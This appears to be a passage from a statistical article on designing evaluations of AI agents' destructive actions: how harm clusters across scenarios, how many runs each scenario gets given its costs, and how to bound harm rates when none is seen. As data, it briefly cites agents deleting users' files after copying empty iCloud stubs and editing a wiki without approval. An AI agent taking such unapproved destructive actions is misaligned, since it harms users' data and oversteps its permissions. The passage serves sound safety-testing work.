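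The 15 are the replications that the paper discusses by name, and the researchers fixed the list before repeating them with GPT-5.6-luna. Five never produced harm, and seven produced it in at least 90% of runs. The main tests had normally given each model three runs. Every replication that caused harm in those tests caused it again when repeated, and none of the others did. Three runs were therefore enough to sort the 15 into harmful and harmless, but not to measure how often each caused harm. One replication, in which the agent edits a wiki without approval, produced harm in one of three runs in the main tests and in 12 of 30 when repeated.

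With equal weights, the 15 harm rates have a mean of 0.569 and a variance of 0.186, and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.059. That gives

ρ = 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.059) ≈ 0.76

The recurrence probability is 0.90, which is higher than ρ because harm isn't rare in this set. The value of ρ also depends heavily on which scenarios the set includes. It would be 0.29 without the five harmless replications, and about 0.90 if the other 15 replications made up 1% of a large pool of otherwise harmless scenarios. The recurrence probability would still be 0.90 in both cases.

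Even 0.90 may be too high for ordinary use, because the researchers chose these scenarios for their hazards, which came from incident reports. A hazard that causes harm in half of runs will produce ten times as many incidents as an equally common one that causes harm in 5% of runs. A collection of incidents therefore already overrepresents scenarios with high harm probabilities, and calculating r from it counts those probabilities twice. If the incidents were a random sample of harmful runs, the plain average harm rate in their replications would be the better estimate of recurrence. That average is 0.57 for the 15 replications and between 0.18 and 0.33 for all 108, depending on the model. The lower figures are probably too low for the agents that caused the incidents, since newer models have stopped making some of the mistakes and the reports often leave out what led up to the harmful step.

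The whole range of ρ, from about 0.2 to 0.9, is far above the diffuse pool's 0.005. With ten runs per scenario, a ρ of 0.2 gives a design effect of 2.8, and a ρ of 0.9 gives 9.1. A thousand runs would therefore be equivalent to about 110 to 360 independent ones.

A smaller test of destructive actions alone found even more concentration. Wang and colleagues ran ten such replications, three times each, in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent did harm in three of its 30 runs, and for both agents these were the three runs of the same scenario. In that scenario, the user's documents are iCloud placeholders, local stubs whose contents exist only online. The agent copies the empty stubs and then deletes the originals. Three runs per scenario are too few to rule out smaller, nonzero probabilities of harm in the other nine, but the result is what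 we would expect if ρ were close to 1.

The causes of harm help explain why it recurs. The researchers took 208 harmful runs by the five models, went back to the first harmful step in each, and had the same model choose its action at that step five more times. They identified a cause in 118 of the runs, and in 94 of these the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. Both conditions are the same every time the scenario starts. Only 14 of the 208 were rare slips, in which the model did harm in fewer than three of the five repeats and in none of three further ones. Nine of those 14 came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so harm may be less concentrated for some agents than for others. The repeats kept everything the agent had done up to the harmful step, so they overstate how often a new run would end the same way.

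### Rerunning harmful computer-use sessions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence more directly, studying agents that operate a desktop computer on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Their system rewrites a harmless instruction, for example by adding a vague request to "clean up" afterwards, and runs the agent on it. If no harm follows, the system rewrites the instruction again, up to ten times. A separate check rejects rewrites that are unrealistic or ask for the harm outright.

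The researchers took 152 cases in which Claude 4.5 Haiku had done harm and ran each five more times. Harm occurred in 57.6% of these reruns, and 87.5% of the cases produced it at least once more. Because the researchers included only cases with a harmful run, the 57.6% estimates r for the kind of instruction the system writes and does not measure how common such instructions are.

The probability of harm clearly varied between cases. If it had been 57.6% in every case, harm would have recurred at least once in five reruns in 98.6% of them, or all but about two. It didn't recur in 19, so some of the original harms were probably flukes, while many other cases must be harmful nearly every time.

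This evidence has two weaknesses. All 152 cases come from eight tasks, so they may represent only a few families. The harm was judged by a language model, and in a separate check human annotators agreed with 79.5% of the harmful verdicts. The judge's errors make harm look more repeatable than it is if it mislabels the same harmless action every time, and less repeatable if they are random. Still, the estimate falls in the middle of the range from the rebuilt incidents, which involved different agents, tasks and scoring methods.

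### A comparison with capability tests

Researchers have published more evidence on how repeatable success is. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, while FRAMES questions require finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model setups.

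The lowest success rate, GPT-4o's 6.6% on the hardest GAIA questions, is the closest comparison to rare harm. With a ρ of 0.30, the chance that a correct answer would recur on another attempt at the same question was about 35%. So a rare outcome can be heavily concentrated even when it involves a fair amount of luck. But there were only 26 such questions, and success on hard questions may not be distributed like harm, so these figures are no substitute for measuring ρ on the evaluator's own scenarios.

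Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as desirable and, following a convention from medical measurement, call values below 0.50 "poor reliability". That makes sense when testing whether an agent behaves consistently. But when estimating an average harm rate, a high ρ means that repeated runs are a poor use of the budget.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

In a pilot with at least two runs per scenario, let x_i be the number of harmful runs out of k in scenario i. An estimate of the recurrence probability is then

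r = Σ x_i(x_i − 1) / [(k − 1) Σ x_i]

and the relationship given earlier converts it to ρ. With two runs per scenario, r is simply the number of harmful runs in scenarios that were harmful both times, divided by the number of all harmful runs.

Suppose a pilot runs 400 scenarios twice each. One scenario is harmful both times, two are harmful once, and the other 397 never are. Two of the four harmful runs come from the scenario that was harmful twice, so r is 2/4, or 0.5. The average harm rate is 4/800, or 0.5%, and ρ is also about 0.50. With so few harmful scenarios, a single different outcome could change the estimate of ρ a great deal.

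These formulas apply to harm scored as yes or no. If the evaluator scores severity on a scale, a few extreme runs can dominate the result. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that rare but severe failures inflate the estimated variance within groups of runs far out of proportion to their frequency, which makes ρ look low. The paper separates whether a run passes a basic hurdle from how well it scores after that. It reports ρ both for all runs and for those that pass, because selecting runs by their outcome can itself introduce bias. For destructive actions, an evaluator can likewise first estimate how concentrated harm is, then analyze its severity separately.

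### Treating all runs as independent

Calculating the standard error as √[μ(1 − μ)/(mk)] is a common mistake that leaves out the design effect. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question in this way. For the 15 rebuilt incidents, counting 30 runs of each, the average is 57%, with a standard error of 11.5 percentage points when it is used as an estimate for a wider population of similar incidents. The formula gives only 2.3 points because it treats all 450 runs as independent, although they provide only about as much information as 20 independent runs.

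Mustahsan and colleagues give the same formula and conclude from it that five runs per task already stabilize an estimate substantially. For a fixed set of tasks, the formula implies that going from one run to five cuts the variance by 80%. At a ρ of 0.56, their value for GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the real reduction is about 35%. Their reported intervals for GAIA don't have this problem. For those same questions, the interval extends 8.7 points either side of the average, which matches a calculation from question averages. The formula for independent runs would give 1.4 points.

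Calculating the standard error correctly doesn't require knowing ρ. The evaluator computes the harm rate in each scenario, takes the standard deviation of those m rates and divides it by √m. If the scenarios come in equal-sized families, the same calculation works with family averages. The calculation becomes unreliable when only a few scenarios have shown any harm.

### Leaving run-to-run noise in the between-scenario variance

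Evaluators make the opposite mistake if they estimate ρ using the variance of the observed harm rates in place of σ_b², which makes the estimate too high. Each observed rate also contains luck from its k runs, so the variance of the observed rates is on average σ_b² + σ_w²/k. This total is the right quantity for the standard error, which should include both sources of variation.

The correction is to subtract σ_w²/k from the variance of the observed rates, after estimating σ_w² with k − 1 rather than k in the denominator, as Miller recommends. In the pilot above, the variance of the observed rates is about 0.0037 and σ_w² is 0.0025. Without the subtraction, ρ appears to be 0.60. Subtracting 0.0025/2 from the variance brings ρ back to 0.50.

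The error is worst when every scenario has the same harm probability. The true ρ is then 0, but the uncorrected estimate will be around 1/(k + 1), which is 0.33 with two runs per scenario (k = 2). An evaluator could wrongly conclude that harm is concentrated and pay for new scenarios unnecessarily.

Mustahsan and colleagues use the uncorrected formula, and its effect is visible in their results. Their estimate of ρ for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions kept falling as they added runs. The bottom row shows the estimates the uncorrected formula should produce if the true value is 0.296 throughout.

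| Runs per question | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ρ | 0.428 | 0.382 | 0.341 | 0.322 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| Expected from the uncorrected formula | 0.479 | 0.401 | 0.353 | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.304 |

The two rows are close except at two runs, where chance matters most. The researchers recognize that using few runs overestimates the differences between questions, and they recommend at least 32 runs per question for complex tasks so that the estimate of ρ stabilizes. But most of the drift comes from omitting the subtraction. An evaluator who makes this correction can estimate ρ with two or three runs per scenario and use the rest of the pilot to test more scenarios.

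## Calculating the number of runs per scenario from costs

The thousand-run comparisons held the total number of runs fixed, which is fair only if a new scenario costs no more than another run of an old one. A new scenario usually costs more, because someone has to write the task, build the environment and check the scoring before the agent can run. If that work costs far more than a run, repeating each scenario a few times uses little of the budget and can be worthwhile even when harm is concentrated in a few scenarios.

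### The budget and the optimum

Let c_s be the cost of building and checking one scenario, and c_r the cost of running and scoring it once. An evaluator who builds m scenarios and runs each k times spends

B = m(c_s + k·c_r)

With B fixed, a larger k leaves money for fewer scenarios. Substituting m = B/(c_s + k·c_r) into the variance of the estimated rate gives

Var(estimated rate) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/k)(c_s + k·c_r)/B

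Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, and only two of them depend on k. The term k·σ_b²·c_r grows with k, because money spent on repeats is not available for new scenarios. The term σ_w²·c_s/k shrinks, because repeats average out the luck of single runs. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k* = √[(c_s/c_r) × σ_w²/σ_b²] = √[(c_s/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The cost ratio c_s/c_r is the number of runs that the price of one scenario would buy. The ratio (1 − ρ)/ρ compares the random variation between runs of the same scenario with the variation between scenarios. It is 1 when ρ is 0.5 and only 1/9 when ρ is 0.9. Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost ratio only doubles k*. The budget does not appear in the formula, so an evaluator with twice the money should build twice as many scenarios and run each one the same number of times.

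Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients to recruit per clinic, or how many measurements to take per patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10, and the formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The study costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight.

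Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived the formula for AI evaluation and applied it to 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. They conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generated answer, the point at which k* reaches 1 on their benchmark. But k has to be a whole number, and moving from k runs to k + 1 lowers the variance only if k*² is greater than k(k + 1). A second run is therefore worthwhile only when k*² exceeds 2, which on their benchmark happens when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as an answer.

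### When scenarios are free, and when there are no more

If scenarios cost nothing, k* is zero, but the agent has to run at least once, so the best choice is one run per scenario. An evaluator who samples from a large pool of existing tasks is roughly in this position. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would give a standard error 47% lower than the 100-task design.

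*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests running every task once and repeating a random subset, chosen before any results are known, because single runs can't show how much runs of the same task disagree. The method was tested on 880 coding tasks, 220 of which got a second run. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the confidence intervals were narrower on average than when the same number of runs was chosen at random, with a median reduction of 31%. However, those intervals cover only the 880 tasks and five planned runs of each. The method would also reveal little about rare harm. If 1% of scenarios contain a hazard, a random 220 would include about two of them, so nearly all the repeats would go to scenarios without one.

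At the other extreme, the evaluator has used every available scenario and can only add repeated runs. These can reduce the variance without limit for a fixed suite, but by a factor of at most 1/ρ if the scenarios stand for a wider population. Zhou and colleagues found that this maximum had a median of 1.34 across models, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical confidence interval by 14%. With the ρ of 0.76 estimated from the 15 rebuilt incidents, the interval would narrow by at most 13%.

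Once the scenarios are fixed, an evaluator estimating their plain average probability of harm should make the number of runs of scenario i proportional to √[p_i(1 − p_i)/c_i], where p_i is the probability of harm in that scenario and c_i is the cost of running it once. At equal cost, a scenario with a harm probability of 50% should get about five times as many runs as one with a probability of 1%. Singh and Yadav (2018), in *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial*, similarly find that a trial with a fixed number of clusters should take more observations from clusters where observations are cheaper.

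The evaluator doesn't know the p_i in advance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses early runs to estimate how much each task's results vary, then gives more runs to the tasks whose results vary more. Across 107 combinations of benchmark and model, it reduced the variance of the estimate by 13% to 34% on average compared with giving every task the same number of runs. The budgets were 8 to 64 runs per task, far more than most evaluators of agents can afford.

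### What the rebuilt incidents cost

Wang and colleagues published enough detail about their spending to calculate k* for tests of real agent failures. These are their costs for one replication, leaving out the runs of the tested models:

| Step | Cost per replication |
|---|---|
| Collecting incident reports | $0.20 |
| Labeling the incident and stating its cause | $0.04 |
| Building the environments | $1.80 |
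| Checking that the replication is valid | $0.13 |
| Diagnosing replications that showed no harm | $0.11 |
| Total (c_s) | $2.28 |

The main tests cost $46.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.54 for GPT-5.6-luna. They consisted of 6,439 sessions across five models, or about 1,288 per model, though one model had slightly more than the others. A session therefore cost about $46.76/1,288 = $0.036 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.54/1,288 = $0.0004 for GPT-5.6-luna.

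For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one scenario costs as much as 63 runs. With a ρ of 0.76, (1 − ρ)/ρ is 0.316, and k* is √(63 × 0.316), or about 4.5. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6-luna and for an assumed cost of $14 per run, which a run lasting hours might reach. The values of ρ in the table cover the range suggested by the evidence on how often harm recurs.

| Cost of one run | c_s/c_r | k* if ρ = 0.2 | k* if ρ = 0.76 | k* if ρ = 0.9 |
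|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0004 (GPT-5.6-luna) | 5,400 | 147 | 41 | 25 |
| $0.036 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 63 | 16 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| $14 (assumed) | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At a ρ of 0.76, the evaluator should run each scenario four or five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 40 times with GPT-5.6-luna. If an episode costs $14, the evaluator should run each scenario only once, whichever ρ in the table applies. If a scenario costs $2.28, a second run is worthwhile only if a run costs less than about $0.36 at a ρ of 0.76, or $0.13 at a ρ of 0.9.

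With $1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an evaluator could build 432 scenarios and run each once, or build 412 and run each four times. The second option raises the effective sample size from 432 to about 500. At $14 per run, the same budget covers 61 scenarios with one run each.

These costs change the comparison between one and ten runs per scenario. In the concentrated pool, where 1% of scenarios lead to harm half the time, 1,000 scenarios with one run each gave a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. That plan would cost about $2,316 at the prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly all of it for building scenarios. The same money would pay for 876 scenarios with ten runs each and reduce the standard error to 0.18 points. Ten runs per scenario did worse earlier only because the plans were limited to a thousand runs, so each repeated run took the place of a new scenario.

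### Which costs to count

The $2.28 covers only the language models that did the work. If a person paid $60 an hour also spent half an hour checking each scenario, c_s would rise to about $32, and k* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rise from 4.5 to 17. A cheaper automated builder would lower k*. Wang and colleagues report that one reduces the total cost of a replication, including the trials, from $3.28 to $1.75. If the trials cost the same as before, c_s is about $0.75 and k* falls to 2.6.

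The run cost should include everything the evaluator repeats. In the main tests, each repetition covered an average of about four conditions, including the hazardous version, controls without the hazard, and versions with an added defense. An evaluator who repeats all four pays four times as much per repetition, so k* is half as large. Since the controls rarely produced harm, repeating them as often as the hazardous version is a poor way to estimate a harm rate.

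The cost of each run also includes scoring it. Scoring with code that compares database rows costs almost nothing, but paying a person to read a long transcript may cost more than running the agent. The formula assumes that every run costs the same, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If later runs of a scenario cost less because the environment is already set up, the best k is somewhat higher.

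### The cost of choosing the wrong k

The variance changes slowly around k*. If the evaluator uses x times the optimal number of runs, the variance for the same budget exceeds its minimum by a fraction

(x + 1/x − 2) × t/(1 + t)², where t = √[(c_r/c_s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The factor t/(1 + t)² is at most 1/4, so using half or twice the optimal number of runs per scenario raises the variance by at most 12.5% and the standard error by at most about 6%. The variance rises by 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a ρ of 0.76, and by 0.4% for GPT-5.6-luna.

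Larger mistakes can matter. The next table shows the variance for a given budget as a multiple of the lowest variance achievable with a whole number of runs per scenario, again with ρ = 0.76.

| Runs per scenario (k) | GPT-5.6-luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $14 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 6.85 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 26.5 |

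A single run per scenario never gives more than 1/ρ times the lowest variance, or 1.32 times here, however cheap the runs are. Too many runs can raise the variance without limit, as the last column shows. An evaluator who is unsure of the costs should therefore choose a small k, and two runs are a reasonable default for agents that are cheap to run. The 12.5% limit doesn't help when episodes are expensive, because k* is then below 1 and the evaluator can't run a scenario less than once.

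### Running an existing suite on a new model

When a new model comes out, the evaluator has often already paid to build a suite. Running another scenario from it then costs no more than repeating one, so the evaluator should run as many scenarios as possible once before repeating any. At $14 per episode, running all 108 rebuilt incidents once would cost $1,512. With only $1,000, running a random 71 of them once is better than running 35 of them twice.

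If money remains after the first pass, the evaluator can repeat the existing scenarios or build new ones. New scenarios still cost c_s each, and comparing the two options' benefit per dollar gives the same k*. The evaluator should repeat the old scenarios until each has had about k* runs, then build new ones and run those k* times as well. For GPT-5.6-luna, 40 runs of all 108 hazardous versions would cost about $1.80, less than one new replication. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, four runs of each would cost about $16, as much as building seven new replications. At $14 per episode, building new scenarios is the better use of money once every old one has had a single run.

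Someone planning a suite for several models can spread its cost over all of them. The run cost is then the sum across models, because each repetition of a scenario runs every model once. Wang and colleagues tested five models with three runs per condition. One session with each of the five costs about $0.084 in total, and k* is about 3 if ρ is 0.76 for every model.

This calculation doesn't account for the age of a suite. The researchers released their replications and reported the results to the developers of the tested models, so later models may avoid these particular hazards without being any safer elsewhere. More runs of the old scenarios would measure the improvement precisely but couldn't show whether it carries over to new ones. This matters less if the evaluator only wants to compare the new model with its predecessor on known failures, and the money should then go to repeating the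 old scenarios.

### Free exam questions and expensive search topics

Three published experiments compare wide and deep testing under a fixed budget. They measured exam scores, rankings of search systems and the quality of researched answers rather than rare harm, so they test the reasoning behind the formula but don't show which values of ρ evaluators of destructive actions should use.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied a case where new items are free. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the budget was counted in model calls. One plan was to ask every question three times in the same words. The other was to use variance estimates from a pilot to choose between more questions, more wordings of the prompt and more repeats. Under this second plan, calls went to new questions until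 the pool of 200 was used up, and then to new wordings. At every budget, the plan with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the second plan.

Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the upper end of that range. Asking a third as many questions from a large pool can multiply the error by at most √3, or about 1.7. The rest would come from the small size of the pool, which the other plan could cover completely, and from averaging over several wordings. A plan that asked each question once in a single wording stopped improving when it had used every question, while the guided plan went on to halve that error. Evaluators who have run out of scenarios for an agent could likewise vary a task's wording instead of repeating it exactly, provided that users would plausibly write it that way.

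The opposite case comes from research on search engines, where evaluators prepare search topics and pay people to judge whether the retrieved documents are relevant. NIST has traditionally spent about four hours preparing each topic, while a later project with a simpler procedure spent about two minutes. Earlier studies mostly favored judging a few documents for each of many topics, but they usually ignored this preparation time.

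In *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2017) included the time needed to prepare each topic. They simulated a budget of 40 hours, with 15 seconds per judgment, and measured how closely the resulting ranking of search systems matched the ranking from a full evaluation. When a topic took two and a half minutes or less to prepare, the number of topics made little difference. At about ten minutes per topic, using 50 topics gave a correlation of 0.888 with the full ranking, compared with 0.868 for all 149. Preparing 149 topics would have taken 25 of the 40 hours, leaving time for about 24 judgments per topic, compared with about 150 per topic when using 50.

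An algorithm had chosen the 50 topics for their ability to reproduce the full ranking, and a random 50 would have done worse. The judgments within a topic concerned different documents, so they were not repeats like running an agent twice on the same task. The result still supports the role of c_s in the formula, since using fewer topics was better only when preparation was expensive.

### Questions, searches and answers in agentic retrieval

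The experiment closest to agent testing is in *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026). It compared agents that planned all their search queries in advance with agents that adapted later queries to earlier results. To answer a question, each agent wrote four queries and read five of the documents found. The budget could go to more questions, more trajectories (complete sequences of searches for the same question) or more reads (repeated answers from the same documents).

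They tried three plans, each using about 34 million tokens. The standard errors are for the difference in answer quality between the two kinds of agent, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The plan with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than that of the plan with five reads and 12.6% lower than that of the plan with three trajectories. This matches what the formula predicts when scenarios cost nothing to write, as was the case here because the questions came from existing data sets.

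Search requests added to the cost of tokens. The plan with 446 questions needed 5,435 requests, compared with 2,128 for the plan with five reads. When Ning and colleagues counted both model fees and search charges in dollars, they could no longer tell which plan was more efficient. More questions still beat more trajectories at search prices of up to $1 per 1,000 requests. An evaluator should therefore calculate k* from the total cost, since a plan that saves on one resource may use more of another.

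### When the pilot gives an unreliable ρ

The same experiment shows how uncertain the variance estimates behind k* can be. On 48 questions with two trajectories each, differences between questions appeared to account for 69.5% of the variance and differences between trajectories for 16.5%. With five trajectories for the same questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. Ignoring the reads, the recommended number of trajectories would be 2.7 times as large with the second pair of shares as with the first.

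Rare harm makes the problem worse, because only a few scenarios in a pilot provide information about ρ. The pilot in the earlier example ran 400 scenarios twice each. One scenario was harmful both times and two were harmful once, so the estimate of ρ was about 0.5, and k* would be 8 at the prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If one of the two scenarios that were harmful once had been harmful both times, the estimate would have been about 0.8 and k* would have been 4. If the scenario that was harmful twice had been harmful only once, the estimate would have been zero or slightly below, and the formula would have given no usable answer.

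It is safer to calculate k* for a range of plausible values of ρ and choose a number of runs that works reasonably well for all of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, k* falls from about 16 at a ρ of 0.2 to 2.6 at a ρ of 0.9. Eight runs per scenario would keep the variance within 8% of its minimum at both ends of that range. At $14 per episode, one run per scenario is best across the same range, so a larger pilot to estimate ρ more precisely would cost money without changing the plan.

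## Stating a bound when few or no harms are seen

An evaluation of a careful agent may end without any harmful runs. The estimated harm rate is then zero, and so is its standard error, because every scenario has the same observed rate. The usual interval, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, therefore has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies such intervals in large samples. The evaluator can instead report an upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm.

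### Harm-free runs that are independent

If each run ends in harm with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all end without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 520 harm-free runs, the exact bound is 0.574% and the approximation is 0.577%.

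If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no harms would have been less than 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand, so it need not be 95%. An evaluator who initially considered all rates equally likely would be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is almost the same bound.

Kaur calculates that it takes 299 harm-free runs to bound a rate below 1%, 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%, and 29,956 to bound it below 0.01%. If one run is harmful, the 1% bound takes 473 runs. The largest of the eight safety suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, so a test on it with no harmful answers gives a bound of 0.14%. A model that does harm in 0.1% of its answers would show no harm on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

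Repeated runs of one scenario are independent evidence about that scenario's harm probability, so the formula applies directly. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 60 runs of the rebuilt Replit case, which puts its harm probability in that scenario below 4.9%. Wang and colleagues give upper bounds of about 20% for a replication with 15 harm-free runs and 11% for one with 30. The exact formula gives 18% and 9.5%. Their figures are slightly higher because they use an approximate two-sided interval, which allows a smaller chance that the true value lies above the upper limit. In their main tests, the 15 runs were three by each of five models, so the bound applies to the average harm probability of the five. Three harm-free runs by a single model only show that its harm probability is below 63%.

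### Harm-free runs of the same scenarios

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 scenarios at random, runs each 30 times and sees no harm. Treating the 3,000 runs as independent gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the average harm rate. But if each scenario either always or never leads to harm, the last 29 runs of each scenario add no information. The evaluator then has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The evaluator would need at least 299 scenarios to get the bound below 1%, however many times the agent ran each one.

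The 3% bound holds for any pattern of harm, because a scenario is at least as likely to show harm in 30 runs as in one. It requires the scenarios to be drawn independently. If scenarios come in families that behave alike, the bound depends only on the number of families. For the earlier suite of 20 templates with 50 versions each, 1,000 harm-free runs would give a bound of about 14%, compared with 0.3% if every version were an independent draw.

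Most pools fall between the two extremes. If the evaluator can assume a value for the recurrence probability r, the chance that a harmful run would be harmful again, the bound is

upper bound = r × [1 − 0.05^(1/m)] / [1 − (1 − r)^k]

This formula describes a pool in which every scenario has a harm probability of either r or zero. That is the worst case because, with the same r and average rate, any other pattern would make harm at least as likely to appear in the test.

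A simpler approximation replaces n in the formula for independent runs with the effective sample size, which is the number of runs divided by the design effect. The table applies this approximation to two ways of dividing 3,000 harm-free runs.

| ρ | Effective sample size, 100 scenarios run 30 times | Upper bound, 100 scenarios run 30 times | Upper bound, 1,000 scenarios run 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
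| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1,224 | 0.24% | 0.11% |
| 0.2 | 441 | 0.68% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.20% |
| 0.76 | 130 | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.7% | 0.28% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 0.30% |

With 3,000 scenarios run once each, the bound would be 0.10% at every value of ρ.

Kaur objects to using the effective sample size this way because it is usually not a whole number and comes from a formula for variances. Kaur recommends modeling the clustering instead, for example with a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the harm probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The objection is formally right, but when no harm appears and harm is rare, the approximation errs on the cautious side. For the first design at a ρ of 0.5, the approximation gives a bound of 1.54%, the worst-case formula 1.48%, and the beta-binomial model 0.75%. The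 beta-binomial bound is lower because the model assumes that many scenarios have small harm probabilities, which would have given harm more chances to appear. An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the distribution shouldn't rely on the 0.75% bound.

The 0.1% bound is valid for the 100 scenarios themselves, even if harm is concentrated in a few of them. If their average harm probability were above 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 harm-free runs would be below 5%, however the harm was distributed among them. The larger bounds in the table apply to the wider pool the scenarios came from.

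We learn much less from a harm-free result about how many scenarios are capable of harm. After 30 harm-free runs in each of 100 scenarios, at most about 3.1% of the pool can have a harm probability of 10% or more. The limit rises to 11% for a harm probability of 1% or more. For 0.1% or more, it is 99.8%, so nearly every scenario in the pool could be that likely to cause harm. More runs of each scenario would lower these limits.

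### Choosing a value for ρ

The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a harm-free test, because the pilot formula for r then divides zero by zero. Health statisticians have the same problem when a survey finds no cases of a condition. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) tells its analysts to use the actual sample size then and to flag the estimate for statistical review. In an agent evaluation, using the actual sample size would give the 0.1% bound, which could be 30 times too low for the wider pool.

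A better solution is to take ρ from similar data. Published values for agents and language models are mostly high. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined seven collections of agent runs and found a ρ of 0.80 in the most heavily clustered one. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule, found values between 0.87 and 0.91 for all 30 models. Those values describe success and failure on related questions, so they are only indirect evidence about repeated harm.

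Harm was rare enough to be relevant in the AIR-BENCH experiment of Broadwater and Broadwater, where Gemma gave unsafe answers in 0.63% of its first 28,470 responses, or about 179 times. All of these came from 84 prompts, each answered five times. The estimate of r must lie between about 0.30 and 0.66, regardless of how the unsafe answers were divided among those prompts. This fits the range of 0.2 to 0.9 suggested by the rebuilt incidents, although single chat replies scored by a fallible judge are weak evidence about agents.

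A value of ρ borrowed from other systems can also be wrong for the agent being tested. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much a new submission's score on 40 tasks would vary if the tasks came from only a few software repositories. With two, four or eight repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other submissions. But ρ, the correlation between tasks from the same repository, ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across submissions. Qiu therefore treats it as a property of a model and a benchmark together.

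It is safest to report two bounds, one for ρ = 1 and one for a lower value, stated with its source. If only the second bound is low enough to justify deploying the agent, readers should know that the decision depends on the assumed ρ.

### When one or two scenarios show harm

A few harmful runs are enough to calculate a standard error, but it can still be badly wrong. Suppose one of the 100 scenarios shows harm in 15 of its 30 runs and the other 99 show none. The estimated rate is 15/3,000, or 0.5%. The table gives 95% upper limits from several methods, both for this result and for one with no harmful runs.

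| Method | No harm in 100 scenarios | One scenario harmful in 15 of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 runs treated as independent | 0.10% | 0.77% |
| Cluster-robust standard error | 0 | 1.3% |
| Resampling whole scenarios | 0 | 1.5% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ set to 0.5 | 0.75% | 1.2% |
| Exact interval with estimated effective sample size | undefined | 2.4% |
| Each scenario counted once, as harmful or not | 3.0% | 4.7% |

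Miller recommends the cluster-robust standard error for grouped questions. It adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them, so runs that fail together don't count as separate evidence. When only one scenario shows harm, this standard error equals the estimated rate, whether that scenario was harmful once or 30 times. The usual two-sided interval here runs from about −0.5% to 1.5%, which includes impossible negative rates.

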